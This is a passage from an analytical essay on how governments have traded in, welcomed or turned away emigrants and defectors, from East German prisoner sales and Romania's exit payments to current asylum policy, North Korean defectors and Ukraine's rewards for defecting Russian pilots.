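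The trade did not stay secret. From 1972 Western newspapers and television reported on it more often, and many East Germans could watch West German television. The GDR complained but kept selling prisoners. In August 1983 Gerhard Reddemann, a member of the West German parliament, confirmed that Bonn had recently bought as many as 350. Young and Smardz explain that the West German government was by then eager to show the benefits of better relations with the GDR. Nearly every West German politician who visited the East German leader, Erich Honecker, in the 1980s brought a list of people who wanted to leave. These politicians could hope for credit at home, but they presented the releases as a success for negotiation and had little reason to use them to humiliate the GDR.

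### Did the payments encourage arrests?

After 1982 the GDR arrested many more people who had applied to emigrate, and West Germans suspected that it was arresting them to sell them. Bonn protested to Vogel but still bought more than 4,900 prisoners in 1984 and 1985. One of its officials had said in 1983 that there was no sign that the payments led to more arrests. Heinrich Windelen, the minister for inner-German relations, was less confident in December 1986, when he confirmed that Bonn had bought more than 2,500 people the year before but would not say what they had cost. "We would not like to encourage (East Germany) to stock up," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times article *2,500 Political Prisoners Ransomed by W. Germany* (1986). In the spring of 1989 Bonn decided to pay only for people convicted of trying to escape, which suggests that it had come to take the suspicion seriously.

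East German records show that money affected at least one prison sentence. In October 1974 a Dresden court tried a woman for failing to report that someone had helped with an escape attempt. The prosecution asked for eighteen months, but just after the hearing the prosecutor general in East Berlin ordered it to ask for two years. The prosecutor told the judge that the extra six months would not hurt the woman, and added, "the Republic needs hard currency!" The court agreed to go beyond the original request. When a prisoner's price depended on the sentence, a longer term could raise it. The later flat rate weakened this incentive, but the GDR could still earn more by arresting more people. The Stasi also charged Bonn for prisoners it had already released and for others it had invented.

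None of this proves that the GDR arrested large numbers of people for money, and Wölbern treats the idea as a suspicion. Applications to emigrate rose steeply in 1984, so the police had many more applicants to arrest. The number of political prisoners also seems to have fallen during the programme. West German officials put it at 13,000 in 1964 and about 2,000 in 1986, though they may have used different definitions. *Political prisoners in the German Democratic Republic* (Wunschik, 2020) reports that East German courts passed 3,000 to 5,000 political sentences a year in the 1970s and 1980s. Bonn usually bought 900 to 1,600 people a year in that period, so the GDR was jailing many people it did not sell.

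There is better evidence that the payments encouraged people to get themselves arrested. About a third of the 370 former political prisoners Raschka surveyed said they had counted on West Germany buying them out. In February 1987 the head of the Stasi's investigation department admitted that the trade had largely destroyed prison's deterrent effect. He reported that 146 would-be emigrants had deliberately provoked their arrest in 1986, about one in six of those jailed for such reasons. The Stasi had an interest in describing its prisoners as schemers, but this admission was embarrassing for its own policy and agrees with Raschka's survey.

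### Romania's trade in Jews and Germans

Romania sold exit permits before the GDR did. Henry Jakober, a British businessman, arranged for Jews to emigrate in return for money and farm animals. Radio Romania International's *People for sale in communist Romania* describes an April 1960 plan by the Securitate, the Romanian secret police, for the Marcu family. The father would get his visa when the first cattle or sheep arrived, other relatives after a shipment of Corriedale sheep, and his son Beri after a shipment of Zebu cattle. The Jewish Chronicle's *How Romania swapped its last Jews for sheep* puts the payments between 1959 and 1967 at $12.4 million, including $3.4 million in livestock. Most of the money came from relatives in the West.

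Under Nicolae Ceaușescu, who took power in 1965, Romania charged for Jewish emigrants according to their education, about $600 for a worker and $3,000 for a graduate. Far Outliers' *Cold War* (2018) reports that Israel paid $112.5 million for 40,577 Jews during his rule. That average of nearly $2,800 each is hard to reconcile with those prices unless most were graduates or prices later rose. Israel refused to pay for young children and retired people, perhaps because it valued them less or expected Romania to let them go anyway.

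West Germany was Romania's other main customer. Budeancă (2015), in *The Merchants of Human Beings*, uses Securitate files to trace what it paid for ethnic Germans, whose ancestors had settled in the region centuries earlier. A secret 1978 agreement set the price at 4,000 DM per person, and Bonn also provided large credits. In November 1982 Romania ordered emigrants to repay the cost of their education, as the Soviet Union had done ten years before. According to Country Studies, this would have raised Bonn's payment per emigrant from $2,632 to $42,105. In May 1983 the two governments settled on 7,800 DM each for 11,000 people a year, or about 86 million DM annually. The order worked mainly as a bargaining tool. By November 1988 the price was 8,950 DM, less than a tenth of what Bonn paid for an East German prisoner. Emigrants often had to bribe Securitate officers as well.

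DW's *Play explores dark chapter of German–Romanian history* (2024) estimates that West Germany paid about 2 billion DM for some 220,000 people between 1969 and 1989. That is about 9,100 DM each, slightly above even the 1988 price, so the estimate may be too high or include other payments. Romania insisted on secrecy, as the GDR did, and Bonn again complied. Associations of Germans from Romania were an important group of voters in West Germany, which gave its politicians a reason to help beyond sympathy. The agreements covered only ethnic Germans, and Bonn did not offer to pay for their Romanian neighbours, who lived under the same dictatorship and whose departure would have discredited Ceaușescu just as much.

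## Why did Western asylum policy harden after the Cold War?

Until 1989 West Germany paid Romania for the ethnic Germans it allowed to leave. In 1992 Romania agreed to take back its citizens when the reunited Germany rejected their asylum claims. Western governments had spent forty years demanding that Eastern Europeans be free to leave, but once they could leave, those governments began to restrict how many could come in.

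### Germany's asylum compromise

West Germany's 1949 constitution gave anyone persecuted on political grounds a right to asylum, with no limit on numbers. Its drafters remembered how hard it had been for people fleeing the Nazis to find refuge. For three decades, relatively few people applied. According to *Refuge and asylum in Germany*, from the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), applications first passed 100,000 a year in 1980. In 1992 there were about 438,000. Rudolf Seiters, then interior minister, recalls in Pro Asyl's *Herbert Leuninger zum Asylkompromiss von 1992* (2013) that spending on refugees had also doubled.

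The German government needed a two-thirds majority to change the constitution. The Christian Democrats (CDU) and their Bavarian sister party (CSU) had wanted to restrict asylum since the mid-1980s, but the Social Democrats and the liberal FDP refused, according to bpb's *Asylum law, refugee policy and humanitarian migration*. They gave way on 6 December 1992, after months of arson attacks on refugee hostels and immigrants' homes. Parliament passed the amendment on 26 May 1993, and it took effect on 1 July.

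Under the new Article 16a, people who reached Germany through a "safe third country" could no longer claim the constitutional right to asylum, on the grounds that they could have found protection in that country. Germany could send them back there even if they had gone to court to stop it. *Legislative Restrictions on the Right to Asylum*, from German History in Documents and Images, lists the safe countries outside the European Community. They included Poland and the Czech Republic, though Poles and Czechs had been fleeing their own governments five years earlier. Every country bordering Germany was now officially safe, so nobody who came by land could rely on Article 16a.

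Asylum applications in Germany fell from 37,000 a month in the first half of 1993 to 16,000 in the second half and 10,000 in October 1994, according to Statewatch's *Germany* (1995). FECL's *Massive decrease of asylum applications* attributes the fall partly to the agreement with Romania. In 1993 the authorities approved 16,396 of the 513,561 claims they decided, or 3.2%. The rate rose to 8.2% in the first ten months of 1994, perhaps because they had cleared a backlog of weak claims. Neither rate includes people border guards turned back, some of whom may have had good claims.

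Germany's neighbours were making similar rules. In 1990, before German applications peaked, members of the European Community signed the Dublin Convention. It made one member state responsible for each asylum claim, often the one the applicant had entered first. Germany should have received few applicants under this system, but many crossed Europe without registering. In 2015 and 2016, Germany received more than 1.2 million applications.

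### Ideology, numbers or voters?

Three explanations for the new restrictions are common: refugees from communism had lost their propaganda value, many more people were free to leave, and voters had turned against asylum. All three changes happened in Germany within about three years, so its 1993 asylum law fits any of the explanations. Events before 1989 help distinguish between them.

The CDU and CSU began their campaign while the Berlin Wall was standing and East Germans were still welcome. They were reacting to other arrivals, since more than half of the applicants in 1980 came from Turkey, a NATO ally. In the mid-1980s many people from Asia, Africa and the Middle East flew to East Berlin and took a train to West Berlin. West Germany did not check them on arrival because it did not recognize the line through Berlin as a state border. Although it had condemned the GDR for a quarter of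 a century for preventing people from leaving, it now pressed the GDR to stop these travelers. In September 1986 the GDR agreed to let them through only if they had a visa for their destination. Applications in West Germany fell from about 100,000 in 1986 to under 60,000 in 1987.

Concern about refugee numbers began before the Cold War ended. The number of refugees and their propaganda value were also connected, since a general welcome for escapees was easy to offer only while few could escape.

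American asylum decisions are harder to interpret. Officials approved 49% of Polish claims in 1984, but TRAC's *Asylum Denial Rates by Nationality FY 1994* shows that 92% failed between fiscal years 1994 and 1999. Poland had become a democracy by then, so Poles had much less to fear at home. The 1984 figure also counts decisions by the immigration service, whereas TRAC, a research centre, tracks the immigration courts, which hear many cases that the service has not approved. The later figure covers only 140 decisions.

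TRAC's figures for countries that were still communist are more useful.

| Nationality | Government in 1994–99 | Decisions | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador | Elected, after a civil war | 7,245 | 92.9% |
| Poland | Democratic, formerly communist | 140 | 92.1% |
| Haiti | Elected from late 1994 | 7,223 | 85.7% |
| Vietnam | Communist | 297 | 82.5% |
| China | Communist | 18,829 | 72.8% |
| Cuba | Communist | 1,679 | 44.4% |
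| Russia | Elected, formerly communist | 2,019 | 39.4% |
| Afghanistan | At civil war; mostly Taliban-ruled from 1996 | 991 | 30.6% |

In the 1970s an American official could say that anyone who had fled a communist government was a refugee. By the late 1990s, fleeing communism was clearly not enough to win a case. The courts were rejecting nearly three-quarters of Chinese applicants and approving most Russians, although Russia was no longer communist. The table has no comparable court figures from the 1980s, so it cannot show that Chinese applicants had once done better.

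### How Cubans lost their special treatment

Cuba is a better test case because its government stayed communist and hostile to Washington while the number of people leaving changed. In August 1994, during an economic collapse, Fidel Castro announced that his police would no longer stop people from leaving by sea. More than 30,000 set out, many on home-made rafts. President Clinton had the Coast Guard take them to the American base at Guantánamo Bay instead of Florida. That September the United States promised to admit at least 20,000 Cubans a year through legal channels, and Cuba promised to discourage people from leaving by raft.

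In May 1995 the United States and Cuba agreed that the United States would admit most of the Cubans at Guantánamo but return those it later caught at sea, unless they could show a fear of persecution. Cubans who reached American soil could still stay, and a 1966 law let them apply for permanent residence. People called this policy "wet foot, dry foot". President Obama ended the "dry foot" half in January 2017 as part of his effort to improve relations with Cuba. The 1966 law remained, but Cubans who arrived without visas now had to ask for asylum like anyone else. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled a temporary entry programme that had covered both Cubans and Haitians.

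The 1994 change came within days of a sudden rise in departures, which strongly suggests that the rise caused it. President Carter had also tried to stop the boats from Mariel in 1980, when Cold War tensions were especially high. But the number of departures does not explain why Cubans who reached land kept their privilege for another 22 years. Cuban Americans were influential voters in Florida, a state that often decided presidential elections. The end of the Cold War probably made it easier for Clinton to send people back, since Cuba had lost its Soviet protector and no longer seemed much of a rival.

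### Had the superpowers already agreed?

If Erik Scott is right that the superpowers colluded in policing defectors' routes, 1989 may not have been the turning point in Western asylum policy. Those routes ran through disputed seas, embassies and the air, according to the Wilson Center. Scott calls the policing "inter-imperial collusion", according to a Publishers Weekly review of his book. He argues that American officials encouraged Soviet citizens in occupied Germany to seek asylum, then made sure the United States admitted only a select few, mostly people with military or scientific backgrounds.

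In October 1970 a Lithuanian, Pranas Brazinskas, and his 13-year-old son hijacked a Soviet airliner and forced it to fly to Turkey. A flight attendant, Nadezhda Kurchenko, died in the shooting. The Soviet Union wanted them back, but Turkey refused and tried them itself. The United States could not easily celebrate their escape, because hijackers had been diverting American airliners to Cuba for years.

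In December 1970, governments meeting in The Hague adopted a convention against hijacking, which both superpowers soon joined. A country that found a hijacker on its territory did not have to send him home, but if it didn't extradite him, it had to submit his case for prosecution, whatever his reasons. The United States and Cuba went further in a 1973 memorandum, agreeing to return hijackers or put them on trial. Either country could be lenient towards a hijacker who had faced imminent death for political reasons and had no other way out, as long as he had hurt nobody and demanded no money. Cuba withdrew from the agreement after terrorists bombed one of its airliners in 1976.

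These agreements show that governments would treat some escapes from communism as crimes if their own citizens were also at risk. They are weaker evidence that governments wanted to limit emigration, because any government has reason to protect air passengers. In 1974 Congress restricted trade with communist countries that would not let their people leave. The United States refused the Brazinskases asylum in 1976, but when they reached New York anyway, it let them stay rather than hand them over. Scott's argument applies better to the Cuban agreements of 1994 and 1995, in which two hostile governments worked together to keep ordinary people from leaving by sea.

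### Russians who opposed the war

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 revived something like the old rivalry. Almost a million Russians have left since then, according to *Why isn’t the West supporting these Russian exiles?* (Sachkova, 2025). If rivalry alone made Western governments generous, Russian dissidents should have found it easier to get asylum as relations worsened, and for a while some did. Germany gave humanitarian visas to about 2,500 activists, journalists, deserters and others between 2022 and 2025, according to MO*'s *Waar kunnen Russen die tegen Poetin zijn nog naartoe?*.

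The government of Friedrich Merz, which took office in May 2025, stopped issuing those visas. Among the families it kept out was Alexei Moskalyov's. After his 13-year-old daughter drew an anti-war picture at school, the Russian authorities jailed him and put her in a children's home. Cold War officials would have considered this an ideal story. The German foreign ministry approved the family's visas, but the interior ministry blocked them, and France took the family in.

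Domestic politics must be the main reason for ending the programme, since the CDU had campaigned on closing humanitarian routes. Officials said that ending it would relieve the budget and the welfare system, but 2,500 people in four years could hardly have strained either in a country of more than 80 million. The new government also ordered border police to turn back most asylum seekers, whatever country they had fled.

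Russians already in Germany found it harder to stay. *他们逃离俄罗斯寻求政治庇护，西方国家又把他们赶了回去* (林, 2026) summarises a BBC investigation which found that Germany's approval rate for Russian claims fell from 29% in 2023 to 6.8% in the first eleven months of 2025. Across the EU, the approval rate fell from 23% in 2024 to about 17% in the first nine months of 2025.

*The judge said he sees no threats in Russia*, published by the Russian exile outlet The Insider, describes the case of Georgy Avaliani, a construction engineer who was sent to the front against his will and deserted three times. Germany's asylum office rejected his claim, citing a statement by Russia's then defence minister that mobilisation had ended in October 2022. American officials in the 1950s would not have relied on a Soviet defence minister's statement to judge the risk a deserter faced.

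Forced returns to Russia have risen sharply, though from a low level:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Russians removed by the United States | 222 | More than 1,200 |
| Russians removed by Germany | 7 | More than 110 |

These totals include people with no political history. Aleksandr Solovyov, who helps Russian exiles through the Anti-War Committee, an opposition group, told The Insider that many of those deported from the United States had gone there for a better life, and that it would be wrong to speak of hundreds of anti-war deportees. Another member of the group thought part of the apparent tightening in Europe came from a backlog, because people who had arrived in 2022 and 2023 were only now losing their final appeals.

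Some of the deportees were plainly at risk. Artyom Vovchenko deserted in 2022, failed to get asylum in the United States and was back in Russia by the summer of 2025, according to *The Trump Administration Deported a Military Deserter Back to Russia* (Benson, 2026). He escaped again through Belarus. Leonid Melekhin, an activist from Perm, was sentenced to six years in a Russian prison for "justifying terrorism" after the United States refused him asylum. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that his court-appointed lawyer said he had gone home voluntarily, but may have done so because he had no chance of staying.

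Under the rule of *non-refoulement*, the receiving government decides who is in danger. Officials who wrongly conclude that a man has nothing to fear can deport him without admitting that they are breaking the rule. Deportees once had some chance of slipping away during a stopover. In 2025 American officials began using a single route through Egypt, according to an opinion article in The Moscow Times (2025). A deportee told the BBC that, on a flight that reached Moscow that December, Russian security officers gave every man papers ordering him to report to a military recruitment office.

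American policy had begun to harden under President Biden. In June 2024 his administration started detaining nearly all Russians who asked for asylum at the Mexican border, after previously releasing most of them. Rights advocates told The Insider that Western governments were campaigning against migration in general, not singling out Russians. In February 2026 the European Parliament approved a common list of safe third countries, which will make it easier to refuse applicants of many nationalities.

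Russian exiles also make weaker propaganda than Soviet defectors did. Russia lets most of its citizens leave, so each departure is less remarkable, and its government promotes no rival economic system that emigrants can discredit. Ukrainians have fared much better. The EU has given temporary protection to more than four million of them without asking each to prove persecution. In their case, sympathy for a country under attack has evidently outweighed worries about numbers.

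### Whom the United States admits now

The United States still chooses refugees by its view of the government they are leaving. *Almost every refugee Trump admitted in 2026 came from one country* (Walker, 2026) reports from official data that 16,287 of the 16,292 refugees admitted in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, came from South Africa. The other five were Afghans. Refugee Council USA (2026), which represents resettlement charities, puts the share of Afrikaners (white South Africans mostly of Dutch descent) at about 95%. Walker's figure is higher, but it counts all South Africans, not only Afrikaners.

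The United States admitted 100,060 refugees in 2024. The ceiling for fiscal year 2025 was 125,000, and President Trump cut it to 7,500 for 2026, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump sets record low refugee cap of 7500*. In May 2026 he raised it to 17,500 and reserved all the extra places for Afrikaners. The ceiling for fiscal year 2027 is also 17,500, again mainly for Afrikaners.

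In the *Emergency Presidential Determination on Refugee Admissions for Fiscal Year 2026* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump accuses South Africa's government and party leaders of inciting racial violence. The South African government denies that Afrikaners are persecuted, and a South African court and independent researchers have rejected the "white genocide" claim that Trump has promoted. The order also lets Afrikaners qualify as refugees before they leave home, as the United States once let Soviet citizens do at its Moscow embassy.

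The Trump administration has told Congress that it will spend about $500 million, or nearly $29,000 per refugee, on resettling white South Africans. It said it chose them partly because they were likely to assimilate, according to ABC News' *Trump administration tells Congress it will admit 17,500 white South African refugees* (2026). That argument is about which newcomers Americans should want and is aimed mainly at a domestic audience, whereas the 1951 policy on defectors was aimed at Moscow.

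A Western country's hostility to a government no longer secures admission for the refugees who flee it. The United States fought the Taliban, who now rule Afghanistan, for twenty years, yet its travel ban has stopped even Afghans who worked for the American mission and already held special visas. In 1975, after losing the Vietnam War, the United States flew in 130,000 South Vietnamese.

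## Which governments still compete for defectors?

South Korea still promises citizenship, money and help with housing to North Koreans who reach it. It claims the whole peninsula in its constitution, so it treats North Koreans as its own citizens, much as West Germany treated East Germans. Few governments now offer as much to people leaving a rival state, though hardly any North Koreans arrive.

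### Fewer people reach South Korea

The figures up to 2024 come from Daum's *As N. Korean defector arrivals drop, Seoul opts to merge Hanawon*, and the 2025 figure comes from The Korea Times' *224 N. Korean defectors enter S. Korea in 2025* (2026). The latest figure comes from Noovo Info's *En Corée du Nord, un effondrement des défections vers le Sud* (2026).

| Year | North Koreans arriving in the South |
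|---|---|
| 2009 (record) | 2,914 |
| 2019 | 1,047 |
| 2020 | 229 |
| 2021 | 63 |
| 2022 | 67 |
| 2023 | 196 |
| 2024 | 236 |
| 2025 | 224 |
| 2026, January to June | 63 |

The total for the first half of 2026 was more than a third lower than a year earlier. North Korea closed its border during the pandemic and has since made the frontier with China, the main way out, extremely hard to cross by adding fences, cameras and strips of sand that show footprints. China has reportedly added hundreds of facial-recognition cameras on its side.

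An official who follows North Korea told the South Korean news agency Newspim (2026) that most of the recent arrivals had lived in China for ten years or more, some for twenty. KEI's *North Korean Refugees Are Increasingly Finding Success in South Korea* also reports that most left the North before the pandemic. The number of arrivals each year therefore depends heavily on when people leave China, so its fall can't show that North Koreans now think better of their government. The cost of leaving (*C* in the decision rule) has risen sharply.

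### What South Korea pays for

New arrivals first go to a centre run by the intelligence service, which checks that they are North Korean. The average stay there between 2016 and 2025 was 62 days, according to Cho Chae-won (2026) in the newspaper *Segye Ilbo*. New arrivals then take a three-month course at Hanawon, a resettlement centre. MPR News (2023) describes the subsidies, housing benefits and local support that follow. In 2024 the basic payment for a single person was 10 million won, or about $7,000.

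Defectors who bring valuable information or military equipment can get far more. In 2017 the government raised the maximum reward for information from 250 million won to 1 billion, then worth about $860,000. It offered the same maximum for a warship or military aircraft, and up to 300 million won for a tank. A defector with important secrets could receive about a hundred times the basic payment. The large rewards are clearly for intelligence. The basic payment must have another purpose, because it goes to people who have been away for a decade and know few current secrets.

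Labour is not a convincing reason for South Korea to seek defectors, although the country has one of the world's lowest birth rates. The government urges private firms to hire defectors, but Cho found that about half of central government agencies employed none in each year from 2021 to 2025, even as temporary staff. Some defectors have done very well. Thae Yong-ho, a former North Korean diplomat, won a seat in parliament in 2020, and *North Korean escapee takes lead of defector aid group in South Korea* (Kim, 2026) reports that, for the first time, a defector heads the state-funded Korea Hana Foundation, which helps others settle. *Number of incarcerated N. Korean defectors rises to 172 in 2025* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that 172 defectors were in prison, equal to about one in 200 of all those who have ever arrived.

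South Korea's claim to be the government of all Koreans best explains the general welcome. The same claim would make it hard to refuse a large influx, but this is untested. By the end of 2025, the South had taken in 34,538 North Koreans. In 1953, West Germany took in that many East Germans in less than six weeks, on average.

### A new name for defectors

South Korean governments have differed in how much prominence they give North Korean defectors. King's *Number of North Korean Defectors Going to South Korea Remains Low* describes an earlier administration that gave defectors more prominence as their numbers fell, because it wanted to emphasise human rights in the North. President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in June 2025, wants better relations with Pyongyang and has changed the emphasis.

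Since 1 January 2026, Lee's government has officially called North Korean defectors *bukhyangmin*, roughly "people whose home is in the north". The unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said that the previous word, *talbukja*, "one who escaped the North", carried discrimination and exclusion, according to Newspim. The new word also drops the idea of escape, which had made every arrival an implicit criticism of the North. In a July message quoted by *Segye Ilbo* (2026), Lee called defectors' experience of living in the South an asset for a future in which the two Koreas live together. The newspaper adds that the public has become less willing to accept them.

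Opponents accuse the government of going much further. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, Park Choong-kwon, an opposition member and a defector, alleged that ministry officials and a lawyers' group had contacted eleven settled defectors and suggested that they return to North Korea. Some ruling party members laughed. Chung said such a thing could not happen, the news site iNews24 (2026) reported. Park did not name his informants, so the charge remains an allegation.

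The South Korean government has continued to let North Koreans choose whether to stay in recent cases. In November 2026 it rescued seven North Koreans from a drifting fishing boat. Six went home and one stayed, according to *6 rescued North Koreans repatriated by sea, 1 chooses to stay* (Kim, 2026). In 2019, however, an earlier government from Lee's party sent back two fishermen who had asked to stay, because it believed they had murdered sixteen crewmates.

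### Two prisoners from Ukraine

The principle of voluntary repatriation, which prolonged the Korean War, came up again when North Korea sent troops to fight for Russia. Ukrainian forces captured two of them in Russia's Kursk region in January 2025. One had tried to kill himself when he realised he would become a prisoner, according to The Korea Times' *Ukraine sent 2 captured North Korean soldiers to South Korea, Zelenskyy says* (2026). Both later told journalists and wrote to defectors' organisations that they wanted to go to the South.

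The North Korean prisoners of war held by Ukraine reached South Korea in September 2026 after twenty months in captivity. Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, announced the transfer at the United Nations. Lee (2026) reports in *Korean gov't effectively confirms repatriation of North Korean POWs from Ukraine* that the South Korean foreign ministry said only that it had consulted Ukraine and that the men's free will, international law and humanitarian principles should decide the matter. By contrast, Taiwan gave the prisoners it received from Korea in 1954 a public welcome and an annual holiday.

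Lee (2026), in *2 N. Korean POWs arrive in S. Korea after 20 months*, reports that South Korean officials kept the transfer secret to protect the men and their families. The government also had little wish to embarrass Pyongyang. Either reason would explain why it did not display two soldiers who had publicly rejected the North. The men may still have intelligence value, and the newspaper *Seoul Shinmun* (2026) reported that the intelligence service was questioning them.

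### People who go back north

On 26 November 2026, South Korean soldiers stopped a defector in her thirties who was walking towards the border fence (Park 2026, *North Korean defector apprehended while moving toward inter-Korean border fence*). South Koreans may not enter the North without permission, so a homesick defector has no ordinary legal way to go back. The South Korean authorities knew of about thirty defectors who returned between 2012 and early 2022.

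North Korea has put some returned defectors on television. In 2017 Lim Ji-hyun, who had appeared on South Korean entertainment programmes, said in a North Korean video that her life in the South had been miserable. Viewers could not tell whether she had gone back willingly, and some in the South suspected that agents had abducted her near the Chinese border. Her statement would be useful to Pyongyang either way, because it was aimed partly at North Koreans thinking of leaving.

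The North shows little sign of wanting Southerners or returnees in large numbers. At the end of 2023 its leader, Kim Jong Un, gave up the goal of reunification and began to call the South a separate, hostile state. A government that no longer claims to speak for all Koreans has less to gain from attracting Southerners, though it still has strong reason to stop its own citizens from leaving.

### Athletes abroad

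North Korea sent 180 people to the Asian Games in Japan in September 2026. During the games, the South Korean magazine *Monthly Chosun* reported that at least two of them hoped for asylum in Japan. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) traces the story to one unnamed source in Japan's Korean community who was said to have links to Japanese intelligence. The magazine gave no names, and nobody has confirmed that anyone applied. The Korea Times' *From sharing podium to hiding smartphones* (2026) describes the delegation's frequent self-criticism sessions and limits on outside contact. These measures show that officials were worried about their athletes, but not that any tried to leave.

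Japan would be a cautious host in any case. It normally bars North Koreans from entering but made an exception for the games. When a North Korean soldier arrived hidden on a Japanese ship in 1983, the authorities took five years to let him stay.

Cuba loses athletes much more often. About half of Cuba's 24 players stayed behind after a youth baseball tournament in Mexico in 2021, and other Cuban athletes left their delegation in the Dominican Republic in August 2026. American clubs pay baseball players salaries that no Cuban club could match. The income gain *G* in the rule for deciding to leave is therefore so large that a player's departure reveals little about *V*, the player's view of the two governments.

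American clubs did the recruiting, but American policy helped turn these job moves into defections. Because of the trade embargo, a Cuban player generally had to settle outside Cuba before an American club could sign him. In December 2018 Major League Baseball and the Cuban federation agreed on a system of transfer fees that would have let players move legally and visit home. The Trump administration cancelled the agreement four months later, arguing that the fees would go to the Cuban government. It wanted to deny Havana money and evidently did not mind if players kept leaving by riskier routes.

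At the Tokyo Olympics in 2021, the Belarusian sprinter Krystsina Tsimanouskaya criticised her coaches online, and officials took her to the airport to send her home. She asked the police there for protection, as Rudolf Nureyev had done sixty years earlier. Poland gave her a humanitarian visa within a day or so, and she later ran for the Polish team. Poland gained a good athlete and a story that embarrassed the Belarusian leader, Alexander Lukashenko, but it was already sheltering many of his opponents, so it had not singled her out for her fame.

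### Ukraine's price list

Ukraine has revived the practice of paying defectors for aircraft. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, it promised $1 million for a combat plane and $500,000 for a helicopter. In August 2023 Maksim Kuzminov, a Russian pilot, flew an Mi-8 transport helicopter across the front after secret talks with Ukrainian military intelligence, which had already helped his family leave Russia. The two other men on board did not know his plan and died after landing. The Ukrainians said the men had tried to escape.

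Ukraine paid Kuzminov about $500,000. Ukraine already flew Mi-8s, so its engineers had little to learn from his, though the cargo included parts for Russian fighters. The publicity mattered more. Kuzminov gave a press conference, appeared in a film about the operation and told other pilots that they would not regret following him. Such appeals can also make commanders distrust their own crews, an effect American planners had hoped for in Korea. In November 2025 Russia's security service, the FSB, claimed to have stopped a Ukrainian attempt to buy a MiG-31 and its missile for $3 million. The FSB had an interest in publicizing this claim, because it warned pilots that the agency was watching them.

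Kuzminov moved to Spain under a new identity. In February 2024 gunmen killed him in the garage of his apartment building near Alicante. Russian state television had earlier shown masked soldiers threatening him, and Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, called him a "moral corpse". Russia has not admitted to the killing. Whoever ordered it, the next pilot would have to weigh Ukraine's reward against a much higher *C*.

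In September 2022, Ukrainian military intelligence opened "I Want to Live", a telephone and internet service for ordinary Russian soldiers who want to surrender. Its staff have received tens of thousands of enquiries and arranged a few hundred surrenders. Each surrender removes a soldier from the front and gives Ukraine a prisoner it can exchange for its own captured men, a motive that played little part in most Cold War defections. Russia operates a radio frequency on which Ukrainians can surrender, and its state media claim thousands have used it, but there is no reliable way to check.

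Neither service offers residence. Ukraine wants Russians to leave the Russian army far more than it wants them to live in Ukraine. It accepts as many surrendering soldiers as it can, and some Russians have joined units that fight on its side, but it has required visas for Russian civilians since July 2022 and admits very few.

### Russia's visa for traditional values

Russia openly invites foreigners who dislike their own country's values. A decree that President Vladimir Putin signed in August 2024 lets people apply for temporary residence if they reject "destructive neoliberal" policies at home and share "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Applicants are exempt from the immigration quota and the usual tests of Russian language, history and law. The government listed 47 eligible countries, including the United States and most of the European Union.

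By the middle of 2025, Russian officials were reporting only a little over a thousand applications, too few to noticeably ease the labour shortage, which the war has made severe. Migrants from Central Asia do much more of the necessary work, but Russia has made life harder for them since an attack on a Moscow concert hall in 2024. From April 2025 their children had to pass a Russian language test to enter school, while Americans who admired Russian values could move to Russia through the programme without knowing the language.

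The obvious explanation is that Western families make better evidence for Putin's claim that the West is in moral decline. Russian media have covered such families widely. But even a recruit whom the state valued mainly for his story could end up fighting. One American, Derek Huffman, moved from Texas with his wife and daughters in 2025, saying he wanted to get away from "woke" culture, and joined the Russian army in the hope of quick citizenship. His wife then complained that he had expected to work as a welder but was going to the front.

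Russia could easily take many more Westerners, and the decree sets no limit. But so few have applied that Russia has never had to decide whether to welcome poor or elderly people in large numbers.

### What happened to Belarus's Western guests

Hundreds of thousands of Belarusians have left their country in recent years, many of them after Lukashenko crushed the protests of 2020. Belarusian state media often interview people who have moved from the West to Belarus. Radio Liberty's Russian service reports that many of these Westerners moved because they faced arrest at home, and that the Belarusian authorities later lost interest in them.

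Emil Czeczko, a Polish soldier, deserted to Belarus in December 2021, during a confrontation between the two countries over migrants whom Belarus had encouraged to cross the border. He said on television that Polish soldiers had murdered migrants, but he offered no proof, and he was in legal trouble in Poland. Three months later he was found hanged in Minsk. Tomasz Szmydt, a Polish judge, went to Belarus in 2024 and became a commentator in the state media. His access to classified material also made him potentially valuable as a source, and Poland opened an espionage investigation.

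Other foreigners who came to Belarus offered only their opinions. A German family, the Schneiders, settled in a Belarusian village and became heroes of official propaganda, but by August 2026 they were moving back to the European Union, according to Nasha Niva's *After the Belarusian village, the Schneiders are no longer bothered*. Lithuania's public broadcaster, LRT (2026), describes videos recorded in Belarus in which a former Latvian politician, Aleksejs Rosļikovs, said that Europe was provoking Russia into opening a second front. This claim closely matched official Russian messages.

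Belarusian propaganda has also featured the country's own exiles. Anatol Vaitsekhouski, who had founded a newspaper and emigrated after the 2020 protests, appeared in a propaganda film with Uladzimir Usaŭ, a former flatmate whom Poland was investigating for espionage. Both men claimed that others had deceived them. After Usaŭ died, Vaitsekhouski stopped turning up for work as a taxi driver in Białystok, Poland. *Białystok Abuzz Over Disappearance of Activist Vaitsekhouski* (Залеская, 2026) reports that he had quietly returned to Belarus. These cases involve a handful of people, and the government clearly did not want its Western guests as workers, since it loses interest in them after the interviews.

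### China and Taiwan

China's offer of $15 million for an American-made helicopter was about two and a half times the highest reward it advertised in 1978, adjusted for inflation. Taiwanese prosecutors said intermediaries asked Lieutenant Colonel Hsieh Meng-shu to fly a CH-47 Chinook to a Chinese aircraft carrier exercising near Taiwan, and promised to evacuate his family to Thailand if war came. The authorities arrested him before he could try. In August 2024 Taiwan's High Court convicted him and several other serving and retired soldiers in a wider espionage case, with sentences of up to thirteen years.

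Chinese engineers might have learned something from a Chinook, but $15 million is a very high price for a design that first flew in 1961. Footage of a Taiwanese officer landing on a Chinese carrier would have been powerful propaganda, and the defection would have damaged morale in Taiwan's forces. China has also paid for the loyalty of people who stayed in Taiwan. In 2023 a Taiwanese court sentenced an army colonel, Hsiang Te-en, to seven and a half years in prison. He had taken monthly payments from a Chinese agent and posed for a photograph with a written promise to surrender if war broke out.

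Beijing no longer publishes a list of rewards for pilots who defect. The rewards it now advertises are for information about people it wants to arrest. In October 2025, police in Xiamen offered up to 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, for information on eighteen Taiwanese officers whom they accused of psychological warfare. Such a small sum was unlikely to tempt many informers, and the police were probably more interested in frightening the officers.

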